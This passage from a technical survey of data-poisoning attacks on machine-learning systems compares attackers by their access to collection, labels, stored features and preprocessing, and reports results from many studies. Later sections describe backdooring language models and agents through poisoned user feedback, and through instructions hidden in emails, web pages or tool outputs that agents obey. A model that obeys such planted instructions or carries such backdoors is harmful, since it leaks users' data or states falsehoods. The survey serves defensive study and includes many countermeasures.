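"Label limit" is a restriction, and an attacker without it can also choose labels. NIST's list is less precise than FAIL about training data. In NIST's list, a customer who emails the company and an engineer who edits stored vectors both have some training data control, although the engineer can create vectors that no email would produce. FAIL can express this difference through W. Neither list mentions deleting records, which an insider with write access to storage could also do.

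NIST classifies attackers' knowledge separately. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker has little or none, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. NIST refers readers to the FAIL model for classifying the grey-box cases. It also notes that knowledge of the feature representation matters most in fields such as cybersecurity, finance and healthcare, where a separate step extracts features before training.

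### Difficult cases

An outsourced annotator may never enter the company's offices, but has authorised access to the training pipeline, so security researchers would call them a third-party insider. The annotator reads the messages on their list and chooses the labels, which StingRay's attacker can't do. They could label a rival's orders as spam if those orders appear on their list and no second annotator checks the answers. They could also help an outside partner by giving the partner's poisoned records the wanted labels. FAIL alone would suggest that the annotator is harmless, because they can't change any features and W is therefore empty.

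A contractor with read-only access can't poison anything, but can pass information to someone who can. On Drebin, attackers who knew a fifth of the features succeeded 3% of the time, while those who knew all of them succeeded 50% of the time. Attackers who knew only a tenth of the training data still succeeded 27% of the time, so a contractor who leaks the undisclosed part of the feature list could do more damage than one who leaks training data.

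Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied how attackers with different roles can help one another. In one experiment, the first attacker copied a model by querying it and recording its answers. The second used the copy to infer whether people of a given sex made up 45% or 55% of those in the model's training photographs. Using the copy raised the second attacker's accuracy on photographs of celebrities from 70% to at least 98%. This was an attack on privacy, but a poisoner could use a copied model as a substitute for the original in much the same way. Such a copy helps little if the attacker can already read the weights, as Duddu and colleagues note for several privacy attacks. Read-only access is therefore most dangerous when the contractor's partner can write to the training data but knows little about the system.

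An AI agent, a language model that uses tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out tasks, can also have write permission. The furniture company might use one to remove duplicates and correct labels in its stored mail. The agent's read and write permissions are as easy to list as an employee's, but its actions depend on its instructions, the text it processes and any notes it keeps between tasks. Anyone who can change these may be able to make the agent alter training data, and so gain indirect write access. A customer could do this by hiding instructions in an email, without having an account on the company's systems.

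*MemSentry* (2026) illustrates the danger of treating "insider" as a single level of trust. It describes a defense for AI agents' stored memory that accepts a proposed change, sends it to a person for review, or quarantines it. (Changing an agent's memory isn't poisoning in itself, because no training takes place.) In a simulation, one verified insider had authorisation for anywhere from none to all of 20 components. Verified insiders received the highest trust score, which set part of the risk calculation to zero, so their total risk never reached the quarantine threshold and the defense quarantined none of the insider's changes at any level of authorisation. When the insider had no authorisation, the defense correctly sent every change that needed review to a person. With full authorisation, the share it sent fell to between 2.7% and 91%, depending on the method used to detect dangerous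 content.

Poison Fountain is the hardest case to classify, because its members may be insiders but use only the access outsiders have. The project began in January 2026 and asks website owners to help damage AI models. According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, the owners embed links that lead AI companies' web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training, to corrupted data. The technology news site Futurism reports that this data consists of computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The attack is indiscriminate, since the project's stated aim on its website is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

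Futurism also reports that the members work for major US AI companies. It attributes this to a source inside the project who spoke to The Register, the technology news site that first covered the project. Red Hot Cyber, a cybersecurity news site that also cites The Register, says that five people are involved and that only some of them work for major companies. This coverage contains no other evidence of their employment.

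Even if the source is right, the attack needs no employee's permissions. Anyone with a website could take part, and the poisoned code still has to get through each company's crawling and filtering. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* says this makes commercial models considerably harder to poison than people might expect. According to Red Hot Cyber, the project was inspired by Anthropic's October 2025 research on how few malicious documents can change a language model's behaviour. That research concerned backdoors, not the general damage the project is meant to cause.

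The members' jobs would matter if they used knowledge from work, for example to write code that their employer's filters were likely to accept. They would then combine an insider's read access with an outsider's write access. Futurism doesn't report that they have done so. If they did, restricting write access inside the company would not stop them, and logs of changes to its stored data would show only the crawler adding new pages.

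## Editing raw data compared with editing features

Suppose one employee of the furniture company can edit the stored emails that the spam filter learns from, and another can edit the stored feature vectors. The first can affect the filter only through the feature map φ. If they type "chairs" ten times into an email, the vector still contains a 1 for that word, because the features record only whether a word occurs. The second employee can enter a 10, which no email could produce. A filter that multiplies each feature by a weight would then give the word ten times its usual influence. The Leverage dimension of the FAIL model lists which features each employee can change, but not which values they can enter.

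Let Z be the set of valid raw objects and X the set of vectors that the learning algorithm accepts. Someone who edits raw data can supply only the realisable feature vectors, φ(Z), which are part of X, while someone who edits features can supply any vector in X. With the same knowledge, labels and poison budget, the feature editor can do at least as much damage, because they can enter the vectors of any poisoned objects the raw-data editor makes, and training will produce the same model. The feature editor does better only if some unrealisable vectors are more useful than any realisable ones.

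### The inverse feature-mapping problem

Many attack algorithms first compute a useful feature vector, x′. An attacker who can edit only raw data must then find an object z for which φ(z) = x′. This is the inverse feature-mapping problem, which *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes as the main obstacle to turning attacks on vectors into attacks with real objects. If several objects share the vector, the attacker can use any of them, but there may be no such object. In malware detection, for example, some points in feature space do not correspond to any valid input (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024, *How to Train your Antivirus*).

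How hard it is to create raw data with a chosen feature vector depends on the feature map φ. If the features record only which words an email contains, the attacker can write the wanted words in any order. The resulting email may be nonsense, but it has exactly the feature vector the attacker chose.

A neural network that extracts features from pictures is harder to reverse. But an attacker can calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the features and adjust the picture step by step, as in feature collision.

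Programs usually allow neither method. EMBER, a public dataset of Windows programs, describes each program with 2,351 features. Most come from hashing, which scrambles items such as a program's text strings and counts how many fall into each of a fixed number of groups. An attacker can easily compute the counts for a given program but would struggle to write a program with a given set of counts.

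In *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021) add that nearly all image classifiers start from the same grid of pixel values, whereas malware detectors use many different feature maps, and an outsider may not know which one a company has chosen. They also warn that even if a feature vector fools a detector, a file built to match it may have a somewhat different vector, and the detector may still catch the file.

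### Side effects and the four constraints

Real objects often miss the wanted vector because their parts depend on one another. Suppose an attacker wants to change a program's vector x by δ, perhaps by adding a call to one system function. The program will run only if the call has valid parameters and the program also imports the code that the call depends on. These additions change other features, so the actual result is

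φ(z′) = x + δ + η

Pierazzi and colleagues call η the side-effect features. The attacker didn't choose them for their effect on the model, so they may help or hinder the attack. But if x + δ is already the best vector that the rules on feature values allow, adding η cannot improve on it.

It is less clear how much side effects matter in practice. In preliminary experiments, *PAD* (2023) found that they did not notably weaken attacks on a refined version of Drebin's features. It also describes earlier attackers who used an approximate inverse of φ. Their files didn't quite have the intended features but still got past malware scanners.

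Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on attacks that use real objects. They framed them for evasion, in which an attacker disguises an input to a finished model. The constraints carry over to poisoning with small changes:

| Constraint | What it requires of a poisoned raw record | Whether it restricts someone who edits stored vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker must have a way of making the change, such as adding code without breaking the program | No, because they change the numbers directly |
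| Preserved semantics | A program must still work and, in clean-label poisoning, still deserve its label | No, because nobody runs a vector |
| Plausibility | The record must look genuine to a person who examines it | Only if somebody examines the vectors |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The change must survive cleaning, such as the removal of unused code | Only for steps that come after feature extraction |

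Poisoning is easier than evasion in one respect. A poisoner can often start from any of thousands of records and discard the attempts that fail, as StingRay's designers did, while an evader usually has to disguise a particular harmful program.

Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that an evasion attack with real objects can exist only if an attack on the feature vectors exists. The reverse is true if the attacker knows how to give a real object any allowed combination of feature values. This condition roughly holds for the pixels in a picture but rarely for a program.

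Attacks with real programs can still be practical. The same researchers evaded both Drebin and a version of it hardened against evasion by inserting working code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones, which took a few minutes per app. Li, Li and colleagues (2020) surveyed the field in *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* and concluded that the success of practical evasion depends largely on how freely the attacker can alter real files. They also found that researchers had studied evasion much more than poisoning.

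### Poisoning with programs that still run

Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, measured how much these constraints hinder a poisoner. They planted a backdoor in a malware detector by adding a trigger, a set of feature values, to harmless programs in its training data. The detector learned to associate those values with harmless software, so the attacker could later disguise malware by adding the same trigger. Antivirus products supplied the labels, and the attacker did not change them.

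In the first experiment, the attacker could change any of EMBER's 2,351 features. The poison made up 1% of the 600,000 programs in the training set. With the most effective method and an eight-feature trigger, the poisoned detector recognised less than 3% of the malware that carried the trigger and that a clean detector had caught.

Next they required a trigger that a tool could add to real Windows programs. Dropping the hashed features left 35, some of which depended on one another. For example, adding a writeable section to a program also increases its total number of sections. Removing features that several others affected left 17. In the runs they used to test defenses, the detector still recognised 56% of the malware with the trigger when the same method used 1% poison. With 2% poison, the constrained attack was about as effective as the unrestricted one had been at 1%, so requiring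 real programs roughly doubled the poison needed in this case.

Severi and colleagues also added the triggers to 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs for each of two detectors. The tool could enlarge files but not shrink them, so most failures involved programs already larger than the file size the trigger required. When the tool succeeded, every harmless program remained harmless. However, only 61% to 66% of the malicious programs still behaved maliciously.

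More recently, Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, altered real malicious Windows programs to get them past a substitute detector, then added them to another detector's training data, labelled as harmless. Edits chosen by following gradients fooled the substitute only 0.3% of the time, which they attribute to the mismatch between feature spaces. A trial-and-error search that added harmless material to the programs fooled it up to 50.8% of the time.

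The least altered programs, which had two additions to the import table (a list of the outside functions a program uses), caused the most damage. When they made up 2.85% of the training data, the share of malware that the detector caught fell from 94.7% to 86.0%. With the most heavily altered programs, at 6.73% of the data, it fell only to 93.1%. The detector's performance remained stable when the altered programs were correctly labeled, so the false labels caused the damage.

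Even the larger drop was less serious than it looks, because the detector's false alarm rate also fell, from 3.2% to 0.9%, and its ability to rank harmful programs above harmless ones hardly changed. Much of the drop probably came from a higher threshold for raising an alarm, which the developer could lower again.

Altering real files also gave the defender more to examine. Dolejš and colleagues checked incoming programs with three models, each trained on different properties of the files. Together the models flagged 95.6% of the most heavily altered programs, and the one trained on file structure flagged 94.2% by itself. But the check let through only 84.5% of clean data.

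### A worked example

An attacker who can give features impossible values may need less poison. Suppose a spam filter uses a single feature, a score that is always between 0 and 10 for real emails. The training set contains 100 legitimate emails with an average score of 2 and 100 spam emails with an average of 8. The filter sets its threshold halfway between the averages, at 5, and treats anything above the threshold as spam.

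The attacker adds records labelled "legitimate". To move the threshold to t, they must raise the average of the legitimate records to m = 2t − 8. If every added record has the score s, the number they need is

k = 100 (m − 2) / (s − m)

rounded up to a whole number. An attacker who edits raw emails can use a score of at most 10. An attacker who edits stored scores might enter 60.

| Aim | New average needed | Records with a score of 10 | Records with a score of 60 |
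|---|---|---|---|
| Pass one spam email that scores 5.3 | 2.6 | 9 | 2 |
| Move the threshold to 8 | 8 | 300 | 12 |

The first aim is targeted, although a few other emails that score just above 5 may also get through. The second is indiscriminate, because a threshold equal to the average spam score would let through a lot of spam.

The feature editor's advantage is much larger for the second aim. When the average has to reach 8, a record with a score of 10 is only 2 points above that target and does little to raise the average, while a record with a score of 60 is 52 points above it. If scores had no limit, one record would be enough for either aim. A score of 63 would let the single email through, and a score of 608 would move the threshold to 8.

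A range check removes the feature editor's advantage here. If the company rejects every stored score below 0 or above 10, each attacker needs 9 records for the first aim and 300 for the second. The check takes almost no work and would never reject a genuine email.

It doesn't stop an attack that uses possible scores. As with label flipping, an insider who can overwrite records needs fewer of them. Changing 8 typical legitimate records from 2 to 10 would let the single spam email through, and changing 75 would move the threshold to 8. Either employee could do this, one by replacing emails and the other by replacing scores.

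### When a range check is not enough

A feature vector can be impossible even though each number in it is ordinary. For example, a stored vector might describe a program with three sections, five of them writeable. Many programs have three sections and many have five writeable ones, so a check on each feature separately would accept both numbers. A rule that compares the two would catch this case, but nobody can write out every such dependency among thousands of features.

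Ordinary values can also do a lot of damage. Suya and colleagues prove a limit on how much harm poison can do to a linear classifier:

error after the best possible attack ≤ clean loss + ε · ℓ(size)

As in gradient cancelling, ε is the ratio of poisoned records to clean ones. The size is the width of the region where the attacker can place poison, measured in the direction in which the clean classifier's score changes. ℓ(size) is the loss on a record that the classifier gets wrong by that amount. A range check lowers the limit by shrinking the region, much as it lowered the top score from 60 to 10 in the example.

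Discarding extreme records may not help much on real data. Suya and colleagues tried two filters that do this on the Enron spam data. Relative to the distance between the two classes, the filters made the region of accepted records about a tenth as wide. With 3% poison, error rose from 3.2% to 28.8% with the filters, and from 2.9% to 34.8% without them. The two classes of email are so close together, relative to the variation within them, that poison can be effective without extreme values.

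Another simple check is to require whole-number word counts, since a word cannot appear in an email 1.5 times. Steinhardt and colleagues imposed this rule on their text attacks, which made the best attack much harder to compute. The film reviews contained 89,527 distinct words, too many for their software to find even an approximate whole-number solution, so they allowed fractions and then rounded at random. The attack was still fairly successful. Koh and colleagues found that rounding can scatter the poisoned records and make them easier to filter out, so they had to redesign their attack to compensate. Such rules mainly add to an attacker's calculations, since almost any list of whole-number word counts matches some possible text.

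### Poisoned features and poisoned images

The clearest direct comparison comes from a 2024 study in which Lu and colleagues poisoned classifiers built on frozen feature extractors. In one set of experiments, they trained a linear classifier to label CIFAR-10 images using 512 features from a network that had learned from those images without labels. In another, the classifier did the same task using features from a different network trained on ImageNet, an arrangement called transfer learning.

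The attacker could add 1,500 records to the 50,000 in the training set, a budget of 3%. Lu and colleagues compared several ways of using it:

1. Poisoned vectors. They applied gradient cancelling directly to the feature vectors.
2. Poisoned images. They applied gradient cancelling to the pixels, either with no limits or with a requirement that the images resemble clean ones.
3. Images made from poisoned vectors. They started with the vectors from the first method and looked for pictures that would produce them. One version used a decoder, a network trained to turn features back into pictures. The other, feature matching, adjusted the pixels of real pictures in much the same way as feature collision.

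The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

| What the attacker adds | Features learned from CIFAR-10 (clean accuracy 89.71%) | Features learned from ImageNet (clean accuracy 93.03%) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned vectors | 36.61 | 43.02 |
| Images with no limits | 29.54 | 39.35 |
| Images that must resemble clean ones | 2.50 | 4.40 |
| Images from the decoder | 4.22 | 5.11 |
| Feature matching, strictest limit | 6.30 | 21.53 |
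| Feature matching, loosest limit reported | 14.37 | 33.45 |

Overwriting the classifier with the bad weights that gradient cancelling aimed for caused drops of 36.71 and 43.50 points, and the poisoned vectors did almost as much damage. The images with no limits came fairly close, but they were meaningless noise. Their pixel values were about 100 times larger than normal in the first set of experiments and 290 times larger in the second, so any check on pixel values would find them.

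The higher figures for feature matching also depend on pictures that could not pass for genuine. On the CIFAR-10 features, the 14.37-point loss required visibly noisy pictures with values up to 5.5 times beyond the normal range. In transfer learning, 12% of the pictures made under the strictest limit were abnormal, as were 18% of those made under the loosest. When Lu and colleagues removed the abnormal pictures, the loss fell from 21.53 points to 7.21 under the strictest limit and from 33.45 to 6.65 under the loosest. With pictures that could pass for genuine, the best attacks therefore caused a loss of about 6 or 7 points, roughly a sixth of the loss caused by the poisoned vectors.

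The result held for other extractors and datasets. In four more transfer-learning tests, poisoned vectors caused losses of 38 to 50 points, while feature matching without the abnormal pictures caused losses of 6 to 15. The losses were largest in a test on scans of lymph-node tissue, which look very different from the ImageNet photographs used to train the extractor.

Altering every image did less damage than a few poisoned feature vectors did. When Lu and colleagues added the noise from unlearnable examples to every CIFAR-10 training image, accuracy fell by 7.55 points on the CIFAR-10 features and by 7.88 in transfer learning, about a tenth of the drop the method causes in a network trained from scratch. Most of the noise apparently has little effect on an extractor that has already learned useful features.

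A range check would probably not have stopped the poisoned vectors. Their values were only slightly larger than those of clean vectors at a budget of 3%, and were within the normal range at budgets of 20% or more. The feature editor's gain here comes mostly from combinations of ordinary values that the researchers couldn't reproduce with a normal-looking picture, whereas in the one-score filter it came from going outside the range.

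Such a picture may still exist, because the comparison measures only what these search methods could find. Lu and colleagues say that reversing the features remains difficult for existing attacks. A better method could narrow the gap, and insiders who edit raw data would become more dangerous without any change in their permissions.

### Whether an insider could inject features

Lu and colleagues do not consider the poisoned vectors a practical attack, because injecting features "may not be realistic". They use them as a step towards making poisoned images. Their assessment is reasonable for an outsider, who can send a company pictures but cannot reach the database where it stores the vectors computed from them.

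If a company trains its classifiers from a feature store, an insider may have write access to it and could then add or change vectors without finding pictures that match them. This is an inference from how such pipelines work. Lu and colleagues didn't test an attack by an insider, and their experiments don't show how many companies store features this way or how well they protect them.

Write access alone would not reproduce the 36.61-point loss, because gradient cancelling also requires read access to the training data and the model. An engineer who maintains the feature store might have that access, or might see only columns of numbers without knowing which model uses them. The figure is best read as an estimate of the damage a well-informed insider could do if nobody compared the vectors with the pictures.

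Such an insider would not need access to the labels, because each poisoned record in these experiments kept the label of the clean picture from which the search started. If the insider changed only the vectors of existing records, a reviewer who looked at just the pictures and labels might see nothing wrong.

In a targeted attack such as the dog-and-fish attack, an insider who can edit features could skip the search for a colliding picture and copy the fish's vector into a dog's record. The fish picture produces that vector, so no check for impossible values would reject it. The dog picture would stay unchanged.

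### Limits of feature access

An insider who can edit only stored vectors cannot alter the feature map φ, which the finished model uses to compute the features of each new email or picture. The insider can therefore change how the model responds to a given vector, but not which vector a new input will have.

This matters most for backdoors. An attacker who edits features could train a malware detector to pass any program with a certain combination of hashed features, but the backdoor would be useless if nobody could write a working program with those features. The attacker would still have to solve the inverse feature-mapping problem when using the trigger. In the tests by Severi and colleagues, over a third of the malicious programs stopped doing damage after the tool added the trigger. An insider who could also change the features computed for new inputs would avoid this problem, but would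 need more than write access to stored training data.

Recomputing the features also undoes an attack that edited them. If the company changes its feature map, or reruns the old one on the raw data, correct vectors replace the altered ones. Any model already trained on the altered vectors stays poisoned until the company retrains it. Changes to raw data survive recomputation because φ processes the altered object each time. They may still lose their effect if the company switches to a new feature map, since an attacker usually designs them for a particular φ.

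Finally, an altered vector no longer matches its raw record. A company can check for this by recomputing φ(z) for stored objects and comparing the results with the saved vectors. A vector that the insider added without a raw record would be even easier to spot.

A spot check is more likely to catch an attack that alters many records. Suppose an insider has added 1,500 poisoned vectors to 50,000 clean ones, as in the experiments on CIFAR-10, and has given each a harmless raw picture. Recomputing 200 records chosen at random would find at least one mismatch about 99.7% of the time. If a targeted attack used only two poisoned vectors, the same check would find a mismatch less than 1% of the time. The company would have to recompute nearly every record to be confident of catching that attack.

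The comparison also requires the raw objects, which the company may have deleted to save space or protect customers' privacy, and the exact version of φ that produced the vectors. A mismatch isn't always evidence of tampering, because some features, such as an app's reputation score, change over time. Finally, the check assumes that the raw data is correct. An insider who can write to both the raw data and the feature store could make the two agree, but only by using objects that really produce the poisoned vectors, so the constraints on raw-data attacks still apply.

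## Access to collection, labelling and preprocessing

Most people who handle training data work on it only before feature extraction. At the furniture company, one employee exports messages from the mail server, several others mark them as spam or legitimate, and an engineer maintains the script that cleans them.

### Collection

The employee who exports the messages can read the company's mail and decides what enters the training set. They can add messages, alter them or leave some out. Any customer can also add a message by writing to the company, but only an insider can alter or omit someone else's mail.

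An insider who collects the data can add or alter messages for either targeted or indiscriminate poisoning, but depends on whoever labels them afterwards. If the annotators are honest, the collector is mostly limited to clean-label poisoning.

Published attacks mostly add or alter records, but a collector can also poison a dataset by leaving records out. In the one-score filter, legitimate mail has an average score of 2 and spam an average of 8. Suppose that 50 of the 100 legitimate emails score 1 and the other 50 score 3. A collector who wants one spam email with a score of 5.3 to get through could leave out 38 of the emails that score 1. Adding 9 emails with a score of 10 would have the same effect. But leaving out legitimate mail cannot raise its average above 3, so the threshold cannot exceed 5.5. Omission therefore suits a targeted attack better than an indiscriminate one. A collector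 could also leave out all past orders from one customer, so that the filter never learns that this customer's usual words are harmless.

The main control on collection is a record of each item's provenance, meaning where it came from and when. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend keeping a stable source address and a timestamp for each item of pre-training data. They also recommend storage that nobody can overwrite, approval by more than one person for changes to a dataset, and regular checks of each file's hash, a short code that changes if the file does. A Forethought author favoured tracking all of a model's training data in a tamper-proof way, but suspected in January 2026 that the leading AI companies weren't yet doing so.

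A hash can reveal only changes made after someone computed it, so it cannot show that the collector left out a message beforehand or that a properly recorded message is harmless. To find omissions, the company has to compare the training set with the mail server's log, which someone other than the collector has to keep.

### Labelling

Annotators can read each training example but can change only its label. Scattering false labels across the whole dataset is an indiscriminate attack, usually a weak one, while an annotator who mislabels mainly one kind of record is carrying out a targeted attack.

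Dahme (2026), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, tried the concentrated version on a model that identifies vehicles by sound, using about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne. Relabelling 48 truck recordings as cars, 0.5% of the data, made the model classify 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up 2.7% of the recordings, so even a model that got every truck wrong would lose little overall accuracy.

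This is a small study, and its figures need careful reading. It reports about 182 trucks in the training set, but also a run that relabelled 192. Cars made up 84% of the recordings, so a model that always predicted "car" would have scored almost as well.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by changing only the labels. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes a widespread belief that backdoors require altered images, and points out that an attacker may be able to reach the labels even when the model's owner collects every image. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied a published label-only attack called FLIP. The attacker trains models on a copy of the data that contains an ordinary backdoor, and records how their weights change. They then search for labels that would make the weights of a model trained on the unaltered images change in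 the same way, and relabel the images for which the search most strongly favours a wrong label.

When Dey and Islam changed 1,500 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10, the trained network gave the attacker's chosen label to 99.7% of test images containing the trigger, a faint wave pattern. Accuracy on clean images fell by about three percentage points. When the trigger was a small patch in the corner, the attack succeeded only 32.4% of the time in their run, compared with 99.9% in the original research.

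FLIP requires more access than an ordinary annotator has. Someone who labels fifty images a day cannot choose the best 1,500 out of 50,000, but someone who can read all the images and edit the whole label file could.

Control over labels can also make up for a lack of knowledge. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, poisoned the data used to teach image generators which of two pictures people prefer. An attacker who could insert pairs of pictures and choose the preferred one needed no knowledge of the model's internals. An attacker who could submit pictures but not judge them had to know which network the developer used to extract features, and have access to its weights. This second attacker used a form of feature collision so that honest annotators would give the desired answer.

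*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) considers a still more restricted attacker, an annotator who can change only which of two answers is labelled better. It calls this arguably the most realistic attack on a language model's preference data.

### Poisoning through antivirus labels

Where antivirus products label the training data for a malware detector, anyone who can influence their verdicts can influence the labels.

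Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, exploited the fact that antivirus products rely heavily on particular byte patterns, while trained detectors summarise much larger parts of a file. A small change to a program z can therefore produce a program z′ with the opposite antivirus label, even though φ(z′) is almost the same as φ(z). If a developer trains a detector on z′ with its new label, the detector learns the wrong answer for the part of feature space that contains z.

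The researchers chose 30 harmful and 30 harmless programs as targets. They labelled the data with 13 antivirus products, counting a file as harmless only if all 13 agreed. They then trained eight detectors, which between them used six kinds of features. With 100 altered versions of each target in the training set, the detectors misclassified 92.08% of the original targets on average. The altered versions made up about 0.06% of the training set per target, and 3.711% for all 60 targets together. With only five altered versions of each target, the attack's success rate was 56.25%.

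The attack hardly affected the classification of other files. F1, a score that reflects both missed malware and false alarms, averaged 97.43% for the clean detectors, and the average drop never exceeded 0.15 points.

The experiment shows that an attack can work almost entirely through wrong labels. The altered files had nearly the same features as the originals, so training on them with correct labels would have done the detectors little harm. Yang and colleagues assumed an outsider who could submit files to a labelling service and see its verdicts, but knew nothing about the detectors or their training data. An insider who can edit the stored labels could simply relabel copies of the target, without having to fool any antivirus product.

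Defenses that look for unusual feature vectors have little to detect in such an attack. The researchers tested six defenses, and the attack still succeeded at least 82.14% of the time on average. One was Deep Partition Aggregation, but they used only five groups, which can certify a prediction against at most two inserted files.

The researchers placed the altered files in the training sets themselves, so the 92.08% figure depends on a developer collecting them. They also tested 60 altered programs on VirusTotal, which uses more than 70 antivirus products. Altering the harmless programs raised the average number of products that flagged them from 0 to 25.9, enough for many developers to label them harmful. For the malware, the average fell from 52.4 to 29.43, which would still be enough for a harmful label. The test is therefore evidence that a detector could learn to block legitimate software,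 but it doesn't show that malware could get a harmless label from the full service.

### Checking the labels

Duplicate annotation is the obvious check on a dishonest annotator. If a second person independently labelled a random tenth of the records, they would see about five of Dahme's 48 mislabelled trucks on average, and the chance of seeing at least one would be over 99%. If an attack needed only two false labels, that chance would be 19%. Honest annotators disagree too, so a single disagreement proves little, but five trucks that the same person labelled as cars would deserve a closer look. The annotators must not be able to choose their own records or find out which ones a colleague will check.

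Duplicate labels help much less when the record itself misleads the labellers. Yang and colleagues' attack succeeded 97.92% of the time when one antivirus product supplied the labels, and 92.08% of the time when 13 did. They recommend treating antivirus verdicts as only one source of evidence, limiting the number of near-identical files, and further checking files whose labels are doubtful or change suddenly, for example by running them in isolation.

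Other common checks have similar gaps. Annotation companies often mix in questions with known answers and give each worker a trust score. Duan and colleagues note that these checks would not catch their poisoned pictures, because the annotators label them honestly. Dahme recommends measuring accuracy separately for each class, which would reveal that a model had stopped recognising trucks, but not that it had a backdoor the test data never triggers. Hashing the label file detects later edits, but not false labels that an annotator entered before the hashing.

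A company can also look for labels that don't fit the record. Dey and Islam compared each CIFAR-10 label with those of the most similar images, measuring similarity in several ways. They scored each version by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen false label as more suspicious than a correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. For one attack, the check scored 0.546 with features from the poisoned model, which had learned to fit the false labels, and 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public network trained without those labels.

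They then removed suspicious records and retrained the model. In one test, SPECTRE, an earlier defense, protected the model but deleted 20% of every class. A different check using the DINOv2 features deleted 6% and left the model more accurate and better protected. In three harder tests, about a quarter of the attack survived. A higher detection score didn't always mean a safer model. One method scored higher than theirs in two of the four tests, but in one case left 2.6 times as much of the attack in place.

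### Preprocessing

The engineer who maintains the cleaning script can read every record and alter all of them, as unlearnable examples require, or only those from one customer. The script may also select the test set, in which case the engineer can keep the altered records out of it. If the finished filter runs the same script on new mail, the engineer can influence the filter's inputs as well as its training, which an annotator cannot do.

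An attacker can also exploit a preprocessing step without changing its code. Image models usually need pictures of a fixed size, so a script shrinks larger ones before training. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) traces the weakness to scaling methods that do not treat all pixels equally. An attacker can therefore prepare a picture whose content changes when the script shrinks it, so a reviewer who examines the original does not see the picture the network learns from.

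Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, hid poison in pictures so that it appears only when preprocessing scales them down. In one example, the stored picture shows only a cat, while the smaller version also contains a faint dog. The attacker has to know the scaling method and the network's input size, which the researchers consider plausible for an insider. The attacker also needs write access to the pictures, but not to the script that scales them.

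A backdoor attack succeeded nearly every time when the attacker changed 5% of the training images, whether or not the attacker used image resizing to conceal the trigger. Concealment lowered the success rate of a targeted clean-label attack only slightly.

Quiring and Rieck also tested two checks that shrink each picture, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original. Neither reliably found small hidden triggers. When the hidden content covered the whole picture, the better check caught 94.5% of the poisoned images with a false alarm rate of 1%. However, an attack designed with the checks in mind made this check much less effective.

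Resizing remains a problem in current systems. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of pictures that have different correct answers but become identical, bit for bit, during preprocessing. They examined 20 configurations used with models that process both pictures and text. They constructed such pairs for 17 and proved that their method could not do so for the other three. In tests on 18 pairs, the models responded identically to both pictures every time.

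That work was about testing models, not poisoning them, but it also matters for training data. An annotator who sees two full-size pictures may correctly give them different labels, and after preprocessing the model receives the same input twice with conflicting labels. Both labels are correct for the pictures the annotator saw, so having a second annotator label them would not catch the problem.

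To detect an engineer's tampering with the preprocessing script or its output, a second person can run an approved copy of the script on the stored originals and compare the results with the files used in training. This doesn't detect a picture designed for the approved scaling method, because the script will reveal the same hidden content each time. Reviewers would have to look at the resized pictures, or the company could switch to a more resistant method such as area scaling, which averages over all the pixels. Researchers have reported that area scaling resists attempts to make new content appear, but Cakiroglu and colleagues found that, at the ratios they tested, it can still erase the difference between two pictures.

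### Language models and the need for inside access

Banerjee and Aarne argue that outsiders can poison a language model's pre-training data. Their example is a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories and, by their account, planted a backdoor in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Like Hu and colleagues, they regard most post-training data as private and conclude that only someone with inside access can poison it.

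They mention two exceptions in a footnote: some post-training data is public, and developers may also train on users' ratings of a chatbot's answers. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested the second in *LLM Hypnosis*. Their attacker was an ordinary user who could write prompts and vote answers up or down, but could not write the answers. The attacker got the model to sometimes state a falsehood, and upvoted it when it appeared. After training on a few hundred such votes, the models repeated false claims about invented animals and financial news, and wrote less secure code.

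The main tests used models with 7 billion parameters and simulated the feedback instead of attacking a live service. In the tests with invented animals, 10% of the 2,000 training examples were poisoned. A company that collects millions of votes would dilute one user's influence far more, unless the number of poisoned records matters more than their share, as it did for the 250-document backdoor. The experiment shows that an outsider could plausibly use this route, but it did not measure how often it would work on a commercial chatbot.

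*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim in another way. Developers often train an AI agent on recorded sessions in which a stronger agent, the teacher, carries out similar tasks. The researchers compared an attacker who supplies poisoned sessions directly with one who can change only a web page or tool that the teacher uses. The second attacker hides an instruction there, the teacher obeys it, and the developer records the session as a good example. Both attackers aimed to plant a backdoor that would make the trained agent leak a user's information.

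| What the attacker can change | Agent's task | Poisoned examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Retail customer service | 40 | 0% |
| Training examples | Retail customer service | 80 | 1.02% |
| Training examples | Retail customer service | 100 (2.5%) | 97.13% |
| Training examples | Retail customer service | 200 (5%) | 99.68% |
| A tool's output | Retail customer service | 200 (5%) | 100% |
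| Web pages | Web browsing | 1,242 (2.3%) | 91.65% |

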